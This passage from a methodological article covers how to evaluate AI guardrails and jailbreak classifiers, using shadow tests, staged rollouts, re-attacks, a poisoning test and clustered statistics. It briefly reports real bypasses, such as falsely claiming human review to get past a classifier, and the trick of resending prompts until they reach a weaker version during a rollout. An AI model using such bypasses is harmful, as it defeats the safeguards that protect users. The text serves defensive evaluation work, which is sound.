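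Random assignment makes the groups of players similar on average, even in traits that are hard to measure, such as skill and persistence. If one group succeeds much more often, the likely cause is the system it faced. Randomizing the order of the three defenses also keeps any one of them from always facing the most practiced players. The prompt-injection competition discussed earlier, in which attacks succeeded more often with a filter than without one, had no such safeguard against differences between attackers.

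Only players who beat the second level went on to the three defenses, and that level was harder with some models than others, so the remaining players were no longer equivalent across models despite the randomization. Pfister and colleagues therefore compare models only by how much each defense adds to the second level. They also warn that they put more work into the defensive instruction than into the LLM check, so the results can't show which type of defense is better in general.

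Pfister and colleagues call a defense adaptive if it uses earlier messages in the same session to detect attackers. Their example defense ends a session after a set number of flagged messages. Such a defense stores more information than a per-input adaptive defense, but it is not a learning defense, because it keeps none of it after the session ends.

They measure the cost to users by the session completion rate, the share of legitimate sessions in which the defense blocks nothing:

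$$\text{SCR} = P(\text{no block in a legitimate user's session}).$$

This measure is stricter than the false-alarm rate when sessions are long. If a defense wrongly blocks 1% of requests and errors are independent, about 18% of sessions with 20 requests will include at least one wrongful block. The measure still misses other drawbacks, such as the shorter answers the LLM gave under defensive instructions even when nothing was blocked.

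With all three defenses combined, ending a session after three flagged messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the defenses had caught on their own. This is because many attackers set off the defenses several times before they succeed. However, Pfister and colleagues calculated the figure from recorded sessions. Players never faced the limit, so they had no reason to start a new session or probe more carefully.

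Legitimate users may also lose more sessions than estimated. The researchers built artificial user sessions by drawing prompts independently, but false alarms in deployment probably cluster, because some people's work resembles an attack. Suppose a defense wrongly flags 5% of requests, and each session has ten requests. If false alarms are independent, ending sessions at the third flag ends about 1% of legitimate sessions. If they all fall on one user in ten, whose requests are flagged half the time, it ends about 9%, and the same users lose their sessions repeatedly.

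### What developers report about live updates

Anthropic has published several accounts of changes to the classifiers around its Claude Fable models. The most recent, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false alarms from the cybersecurity safeguards than Fable 5 had at launch. The model and the rules had also changed, and users are now allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities. It is therefore unclear how much of the reduction came from better classifiers.

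Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes a more specific update. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to permit more harmless uses, created training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic says the classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but does not say how many it misses.

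The opposite happened in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms on routine coding. The report gives no figure for how well the classifier blocks new variants of the technique. Like the August report, it also gives a number for only one of the two error rates, in this case omitting the false alarm rate, so readers can't tell whether the update made the classifier more accurate or just moved its operating point.

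The June case also shows that testing before release can miss bypasses. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had drawn about 100,000 attempts on Fable 5 and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. It produced two jailbreaks for specific tasks and none that worked broadly. The US government learned of the Amazon bypass within three days of the model's release. According to Anthropic, the bypass was minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws.

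Some vulnerability reports lead to much larger changes than others. US and UK government testers found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed a request could get it past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another of their jailbreaks hid harmful exchanges so well that the company redesigned part of its safeguards instead of fixing only that exploit. Counting each change as one update would hide the large difference in effort.

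### What field data leave out

The most serious gap in deployment records is undetected attacks. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed in a month and the operator detects 20% of them, recording 200 breaches. An update then cuts successful attacks to 500 a month, and better monitoring raises the detection rate to 60%. The operator now records 300 breaches, so the defense appears to have become worse.

Anthropic looks for missed attacks by running stronger classifiers on stored conversations, paying for reports of jailbreaks that work broadly, and hiring companies to watch forums and black markets. These methods find more attacks but don't show what share is still missing. To estimate that share, an operator can have reviewers label a random sample of the requests that the defense allowed. The sample has to be large because attacks are rare. If reviewers find no attacks in 3,000 allowed requests, the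 true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10,000 attacks in 10 million requests.

Field data also depend on the defense that collected them, so replaying Sangfor's record to another guardrail would not reproduce what that guardrail would have learned in deployment.

If attacks on a service fall after an update, attackers may have given up or switched to a competitor. Which one happened matters less to the operator than to anyone interested in total harm. In the June case, every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, so blocking it in Fable 5 would not have stopped a determined attacker.

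Even a complete list of breaches would need weighting, since some do far more harm than others. Anthropic has proposed a five-level severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak's score can change over time. For example, one that helps an attacker discover a serious software flaw is dangerous while the flaw is unknown, but adds nothing once every scanner detects it. A comparison between two periods should therefore score all breaches against the tools available on a single date.

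Operators usually replace one version of a defense with the next, so the two versions receive different traffic. A drop in attacks after an update could come from the new version, a school holiday or the end of one group's campaign.

### Shadow tests and staged rollouts

A shadow test removes the difference in traffic by having the candidate judge the same live requests as the current version. Only the current version's decisions take effect. Reviewers can concentrate on the requests where the two versions disagree. In this invented example, they have labeled all of these disagreements.

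| | Harmless requests | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked only by the current version | 380 | 20 |
| Blocked only by the candidate | 150 | 50 |

The candidate would have raised 230 fewer false alarms and stopped 30 more attacks. Requests that both versions block or both allow don't affect these differences, so 600 labels are enough even if the service handled a million requests. But the reviewers don't know how many attacks both versions missed, so they can't tell whether stopping 30 more is a large or tiny improvement.

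Cunningham and colleagues ran their newest classifier system as a shadow test on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of requests. They compare this with the 0.38% reported in an earlier paper on the previous generation of classifiers, which gives an 87% reduction. However, their own summary table lists 0.073% for their version of the previous generation, which would make the reduction about a third. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%. All of these are refusal rates, and some of the refused requests may have been real attacks.

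The shadow test could not measure robustness, because attackers never saw the candidate's decisions and could not adapt to them. Cunningham and colleagues tested robustness separately with paid attackers, who found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. Attackers had found five in 569,000 attempts against the previous design. If the two designs were equally robust, attackers would still find one or none of the six vulnerabilities in the smaller campaign about half the time.

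A shadow test also gives incomplete evidence about a candidate that checks replies as well as prompts. If the current version blocks a request before the model answers, the candidate has no reply to check. The operator can generate a reply privately, but must then guess how the conversation would have continued.

A staged rollout lets the candidate act on a small share of traffic, then on more if nothing goes wrong. Uber uses a shadow test and a staged rollout in turn, while Ming and colleagues mention a release review but neither of these methods. If the operator randomly selects which traffic the candidate handles and keeps the old version running on the rest, a staged rollout becomes an experiment like the one in Lakera's game, with real users and attackers who can react.

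Staged rollouts are much better at detecting false alarms than missed attacks. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a week and sends 1% of them to the candidate. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% would produce about 50 false alarms a week, and a doubling to 100 would be obvious. If attackers succeed once per 100,000 requests, the candidate would have about one breach a week, and the operator would need many weeks to tell whether the update had halved the rate. The operator can find out sooner by running a re-attack test with paid attackers.

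If the operator assigns each request to a version separately, an attacker can keep resending a prompt until it reaches the weaker one. If that version gets 10% of requests, 20 tries give an 88% chance of reaching it at least once. Assigning whole accounts or organizations to one version makes this harder, although an attacker can still open several accounts. Attackers who find the old version easier to get past may also concentrate on it, which would make the candidate look safer than it would be if it were the only version available.

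If two update procedures run side by side but both learn from all the traffic, each benefits from attacks that the other discovered. To compare the complete procedures, including how well they find new attacks, the operator has to let each learn only from its own share of the traffic. Sharing the data is fairer for comparing how well the procedures learn from the same examples, and it protects users sooner.

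## A worked comparison of two learning defenses

A laboratory test can compare defenses both with separate data and with shared data, because the tester can rerun the same recorded traffic as often as needed. The example below compares two defenses for a company's chatbot over six months. The company, the defenses and the figures are invented.

Both defenses start from the same guardrail, a small language model that gives each request a suspicion score. Defense A retrains the guardrail's weights every month. Defense B keeps the weights fixed and adds written rules to a memory. The guardrail reads the most relevant rules along with each request, so B also produces a score and has an adjustable threshold.

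Each defense may choose 1,000 requests a month for human labeling. A picks requests whose scores are close to the threshold, and B picks those whose replies an LLM judge rates as harmful, so they collect different data from the same traffic. The tester generates a reply to every recorded request so that neither defense depends on which requests an older defense let through.

### Four control arms

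The test has six arms: A, B and four controls.

- Frozen start: the starting guardrail uses its whole tuning budget before the first month and never changes again.
- Plain retraining: the guardrail retrains each month on 1,000 random requests from the same stream, without A's method of choosing examples or its synthetic attacks.
- A with B's data: A's update method learns from the requests that B chose, in the same order.
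- B with A's data: B's update method learns from the requests that A chose.

| Arms compared | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Plain retraining and frozen start | The value of new data |
| A and plain retraining | A's choice of examples and its synthetic attacks |
| A and A with B's data | The data collected, using A's update method |
| B and B with A's data | The data collected, using B's update method |
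| A and B with A's data | The update method, using A's data |
| B and A with B's data | The update method, using B's data |

Comparing A directly with B mixes the last two kinds of difference. Plain retraining is also a better control for A than for B, since B never retrains. A closer control for B would store past attacks without turning them into rules. Le and colleagues tested their memory defense with storage alone and then with rules added. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98.0% to 42.3% when the defense only stored successful attacks, to 28.1% when it also wrote rules from them, and to 17.8% when it merged related rules as well. Storage alone produced about 70% of the total reduction.

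Swapping data between learners has precedents in other fields. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) trained one model on examples that another had selected. According to *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023), the result was that a model could learn more from a random sample than from examples chosen by a different type of model. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) paired two agents learning to play Atari games. One agent played, and the other learned from the first one's experience, in the same order and with the same algorithm. The second agent generally failed to learn well from data that was good enough for the first.

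Something similar could happen to a defense. If A already confidently detects encoded requests, it will not select them for labeling, so B will learn little about them from A's data. A poor result in an exchanged-data arm therefore shows that the data did not suit that learner, though it may still be useful to another.

### The budget ledger

Each arm gets the same tuning budget of $20,000, so that extra tuning cannot decide the result.

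| | Price | A | B | Plain retraining | Frozen start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | None | 40 | 120 | 60 | 40 |
| Computer hours | $3 | 2,000 | 200 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Labels | $1 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Generated examples | $0.02 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Judge calls | $0.02 | 50,000 | 400,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Human hours | $100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

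Plain retraining generates no examples, so the money for that goes to trying more settings. Each exchanged-data arm gets the same allowances as the arm whose update method it uses. The cost of its labels is also deducted from its budget, even though the labels already exist, because that money could otherwise go to more tuning.

The ledger leaves out the cost of running the defenses. B's rules make every prompt longer, which adds $0.40 per 1,000 requests. At 10 million requests, that is $4,000 a month, so B's extra running cost equals its whole tuning budget within five months. The tester should report this cost separately, since an operator will pay it for as long as the defense is in use.

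### Six rounds of updates

The tester splits the data by date and keeps each attack campaign in one pool.

| Stage | Data to learn from | Gate set | Attack tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | Traffic up to December | December | Trial attacks on the starting guardrail |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | January, then February | Same month, other campaigns | None |
| Round 3 | March | Same month, other campaigns | First re-attack |
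| Rounds 4 and 5 | April, then May | Same month, other campaigns | None |
| Round 6 | June | Same month, other campaigns | Second re-attack, poisoning test |
| After round 6 | None | None | Final test set from July |

The final test set has 1,350 attacks from 12 attack families that do not appear in the earlier data, and 10,000 harmless requests. Nobody involved in building the defenses sees this set or the results of the first re-attack until round 6 is over.

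Each monthly gate set has 500 attacks and 5,000 harmless requests. The tester sets the candidate's threshold so that it blocks 1% of the harmless requests. The candidate passes if its attack success rate is at least 2 percentage points lower than the current version's. After round 6, the tester checks the June thresholds on July's harmless requests. A block rate between 0.8% and 1.2% counts as a match, because chance alone could produce a difference of 0.2 percentage points. A blocks 1.0% and B blocks 1.1%. If either fell outside this range, the tester would report its attack success rate at both the June threshold and a corrected one.

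The harmless requests should come from the company's own traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their safeguards to block 1% of 805 general instructions from an outside collection, and found that the safeguards blocked a different share of other harmless prompts.

Each arm may submit up to five candidates per round, and the tester records all of them. A's developers built 40 candidates, of which 3 crashed, 19 were never submitted, 13 failed at the gate and 5 passed. B's developers built 120, of which 1 crashed, 95 were never submitted, 19 failed and 5 passed. Each defense therefore kept its old version in one of the six rounds. B had more chances to produce a lucky gate score, so the comparison uses only the final test set and the re-attacks.

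In each re-attack, two new attackers try to get past every version under test. One is a language model that rewrites its prompts, and the other is a genetic search. Each attacker gets 200 queries for each of 300 harmful goals and starts from scratch on every goal. The attack succeeds if either attacker reaches the goal. The tester repeats everything with three random seeds and averages the results.

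The 200 queries for one goal count as a single trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. If an attacker used what it learned on one goal against the next, the 300 goals would not be independent either. Kaur also shows that when an attack succeeds almost equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its result is weak evidence of which kind was tested. The tester therefore used the trial attacks before round 1 to find a query budget at which the starting guardrail fails on about half of the goals.

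The tester also chooses the judge of success before the first attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an attack that asks the same harmful question many times. Its measured success rate was 100% of goals when the check only looked for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model graded the answers. Even a good judge adds uncertainty. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications because they left out the uncertainty from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. Repeating part of the grading with a second judge and a reworded prompt shows how much these choices affect the results.

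For the poisoning test, A, B and plain retraining learn again from a copy of the stream in which an attacker wrote 0.5% of the requests. The attacker wants the guardrail to block harmless questions about employment law and designs separate poisoned requests for each arm. The tester then measures how many of 500 such questions each arm blocks.

### How many attacks, and from how many families

The testers want to be able to detect a fall in attack success from $p_1 = 10\%$ to $p_2 = 7\%$. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With different attacks in each arm, the number needed per arm is

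$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 1{,}350.$$

The first number in the formula comes from the 5% risk and the second from the 80% power. Rarer failures need larger tests. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per arm.

This formula assumes that the attacks are independent, but attacks from one family tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which this clustering increases the variance of the result. With $m$ attacks per family and a within-family correlation of $\rho$, it is

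$$\text{design effect} = 1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 1,350 attacks from 12 families, the average number of attacks per family, $m$, is 112.5. A within-family correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of about 6.6, so the 1,350 attacks provide only about as much information as 205 independent ones. The test could reliably detect a fall from 10% only if the rate dropped to about 3% or lower.

| Families | Attacks per arm | Design effect | Effective number of attacks |
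|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,350 | 6.6 | 205 |
| 12 | 2,700 | 12.2 | 221 |
| 24 | 1,350 | 3.8 | 359 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 3.0 | 1,356 |

Doubling the number of prompts adds 16 effective attacks, while spreading the original number over twice as many families adds 154. The testers should therefore look for more families before they write more prompts. With 12 families, even an unlimited number of prompts would be equivalent to only 240 independent attacks.

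*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. The number of groups per arm must be larger than the sample size for independent patients multiplied by the correlation. In this comparison the product is 1,350 × 0.05 = 67.5, so a test that used separate families for each arm would need at least 68 families per arm, however many prompts each family contained.

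Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the same effect in language-model benchmarks. A model's score on 100 math problems had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The correlation was about 0.74 between math problems from the same template and about 0.04 between coding tasks from the same software project. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, has a correlation of about 0.9 and a design effect of about 40. Correcting for this widened its margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, too wide to separate the three leading models.

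A correlation of 0.05 is therefore only a planning assumption. Testers can estimate the real value from earlier results on the same kind of attack. Qiu recommends using at least 15 sources, because estimates from fewer were much less reliable.

### Results

The table shows how often attacks succeeded at matched false-alarm rates and how many employment-law questions each arm blocked after poisoning. The tester saved money by running the exchanged-data arms only on the final tests.

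| Arm | Recorded attacks | Re-attack, round 3 | Re-attack, round 6 | Law questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen start | 16.0% | 51% | 52% | 1% |
| Plain retraining | 11.0% | 47% | 46% | 24% |
| A | 7.0% | 43% | 41% | 35% |
| B | 10.0% | 38% | 32% | 12% |
| A with B's data | 8.1% | Not run | 35% | Not run |
| B with A's data | 9.2% | Not run | 37% | Not run |

A stops more of the recorded attacks, and B holds up better against new attackers. On recorded attacks, A gains 9 points over the frozen start, but plain retraining on new data accounts for 5 of them.

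The exchanged-data arms help explain why A leads on recorded attacks but B leads in the last re-attack. In the last re-attack, giving B's data to A lowers attack success from 41% to 35%, and then switching to B's update method lowers it to 32%. Making the same changes in the opposite order lowers it from 41% to 37% and then to 32%. B's choice of data therefore accounts for 5 or 6 points of its 9-point lead, and its update method for 3 or 4. On recorded attacks, the update method matters more, accounting for about 2 points of A's 3-point lead. Each step is roughly as uncertain as the overall lead, so these results can guide further study but don't establish the cause.

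### How certain are the two leads?

The testers ran the same 1,350 recorded attacks against A and B, so they can compare the defenses attack by attack. Sixty-one attacks beat both defenses, 34 beat only A, and 74 beat only B. A's lead is therefore 40 attacks, or 3.0 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired analysis because two models often find the same questions hard, and that shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of attacks that beat only one defense, the standard error of the lead is

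$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.77 \text{ points}.$$

Treating the two arms as separate samples would give 1.07 points. Pairing therefore halves the variance, as doubling the number of attacks would.

This calculation still doesn't account for the families, which the tester can do by resampling whole families. A program draws 12 families at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the attacks in each, and recalculates A's lead. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because differently worded versions of one question are not independent.

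With few families, such intervals are too narrow. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time when Qiu resampled templates, and 51% of the time when the calculation ignored templates. A safer method with 12 families is to treat each family's difference as one observation. In the example, the numbers of extra attacks that beat B in each family are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, −2 and −3. Their standard deviation is 3.9, and dividing by $\sqrt{12}$ gives a standard error of 1.1 attacks per family, or 0.99 points. For 12 observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.20 instead of 1.96.

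| Method | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|
| Paired, ignoring families | 1.5 to 4.5 points |
| Paired, resampling families | 1.1 to 4.8 points |
| Paired, one observation per family | 0.8 to 5.1 points |

The first interval is enough for a claim about these 12 families. A claim about future attack families requires the last interval and the assumption that they will resemble these 12.

Clustering reduced precision less than the planning figures suggested, since the design effect for A's lead is only about 1.7. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) explains that when a medical study compares two treatments within every hospital, differences between hospitals affect both groups equally and cancel out, so the design effect can fall below 1. This model assumes that the treatment works equally well everywhere, but a defense may do much better on some families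 than on others. That variation does not cancel, so testers should not count on a small design effect when planning a test.

In the re-attack, each attacker writes different prompts for each defense, so the testers can pair the results only by harmful goal. The results also vary more by chance. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against an undefended model, the two sets of successes had a correlation of only 0.62. In the example, the frozen start did not change between rounds 3 and 6, so its move from 51% to 52% comes from the attack runs alone. Resampling the 300 goals gives an interval of 4 to 14 points for B's lead.

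The order of the stream can also favor one defense by chance. The testers repeated the six rounds in five orders, shuffling the campaigns within each month but keeping the months in sequence. Attack success on the final test set ranged from 6.4% to 7.9% for A and from 9.1% to 11.0% for B, so A did better in every order. They had the resources to repeat the re-attack for only one extra order, and B did better again.

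Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend varying many random factors at once in such reruns, including the data split, the order of training examples and the starting weights. They also cut computing time from 1,070 hours to 21 by searching for settings once and reusing them for 100 runs, instead of repeating the full search each time. The faster method is slightly biased, but it improved greatly when all the other factors varied.

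They then calculate the share of runs in which one method beats the other. A method passes their test if the confidence interval for that share has a lower limit above 50% and an upper limit above 75%. The lower limit is about 47% after four wins in four runs and about 55% after five wins in five, so a method that wins every run needs at least five runs to pass. In their simulations, using a single run missed about 75% of real improvements, compared with about 30% for this test.

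### Reporting two winners

The testers can report both leads with their intervals and leave the choice to the operator. Averaging the two attack columns would put B ahead, but only because an average weights recorded attacks and new attackers equally.

A break-even point is more useful. Suppose a share $w$ of attackers each try one known technique once, and the rest keep revising their prompts for 200 queries. A and B let the same share of attackers succeed when

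$$7w + 41(1-w) = 10w + 32(1-w),$$

which gives $w = 75\%$. A is the better choice if more than three-quarters of attackers copy known techniques, and B is better otherwise. Using the ends of the two intervals moves the break-even point anywhere between 44% and 95%, so an operator who expects a mixture near the middle has no strong reason to prefer either. An operator who fears one serious breach by a patient attacker should give the re-attack more weight, and one who cannot check where the training data came from should also consider A's weakness to poisoning.

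The testers should also publish the results for each attack family. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) found that some attack families were almost harmless even without a defense while others nearly always worked, so an overall success rate depends partly on the mix of attacks. In the example, B did better in two of the 12 families, and a test set with more attacks from those two could have put B ahead.

### What to cut when money is short

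The cuts below are in a sensible order, starting with the least harmful.

| Cut | What the testers lose |
|---|---|
| The re-attack after round 3 | Evidence of whether resistance is still improving |
| Both exchanged-data arms | The ability to separate the effects of data and update method |
| Half the prompts in each family | An eighth of the effective attacks behind each arm's own rate, and over a third of those behind the paired lead |
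| Four of the five stream orders | Evidence that the winner did not depend on a lucky order |
| Plain retraining | Evidence that A adds anything to ordinary use of new data |

The frozen start, the matched false-alarm rate, the untouched test set and the final re-attack should stay, because the main result could be spurious if any one of them is missing. The final re-attack still needs both kinds of attacker. The poisoning test can be cut to a single round but should not be dropped. Keeping the ledger and candidate record adds almost no work. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) handles the paired and clustered calculations.

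### A reporting template

Kaur proposes a form with 22 fields for reporting attack tests that find no harm. A comparison of learning defenses can fit the essentials into 12 lines:

1. Claim: the defenses, the threat and the attack families that the result covers.
2. Registration: the date, gate rule, judge and main measure fixed in advance.
3. Arms: the starting version, every control and any arm left out.
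4. Budget: all six kinds of resources for each arm, plus running costs.
5. Data: dates, splits, earlier exposure to the test attacks and number of families.
6. Operating point: the target false-alarm rate and the rate measured on new requests.
7. Candidates: how many the developers built, dropped, rejected, accepted and rolled back.
8. Replay: attack success overall and by family, with the range over stream orders.
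9. Re-attack: attacker types, knowledge, queries, seeds and success after each tested round.
10. Poisoning: the attacker's share of the data and the harm to targeted requests.
11. Uncertainty: paired differences, the unit resampled, the within-family correlation and 95% intervals.
12. Choice: the conditions under which each defense is better, and any break-even point.
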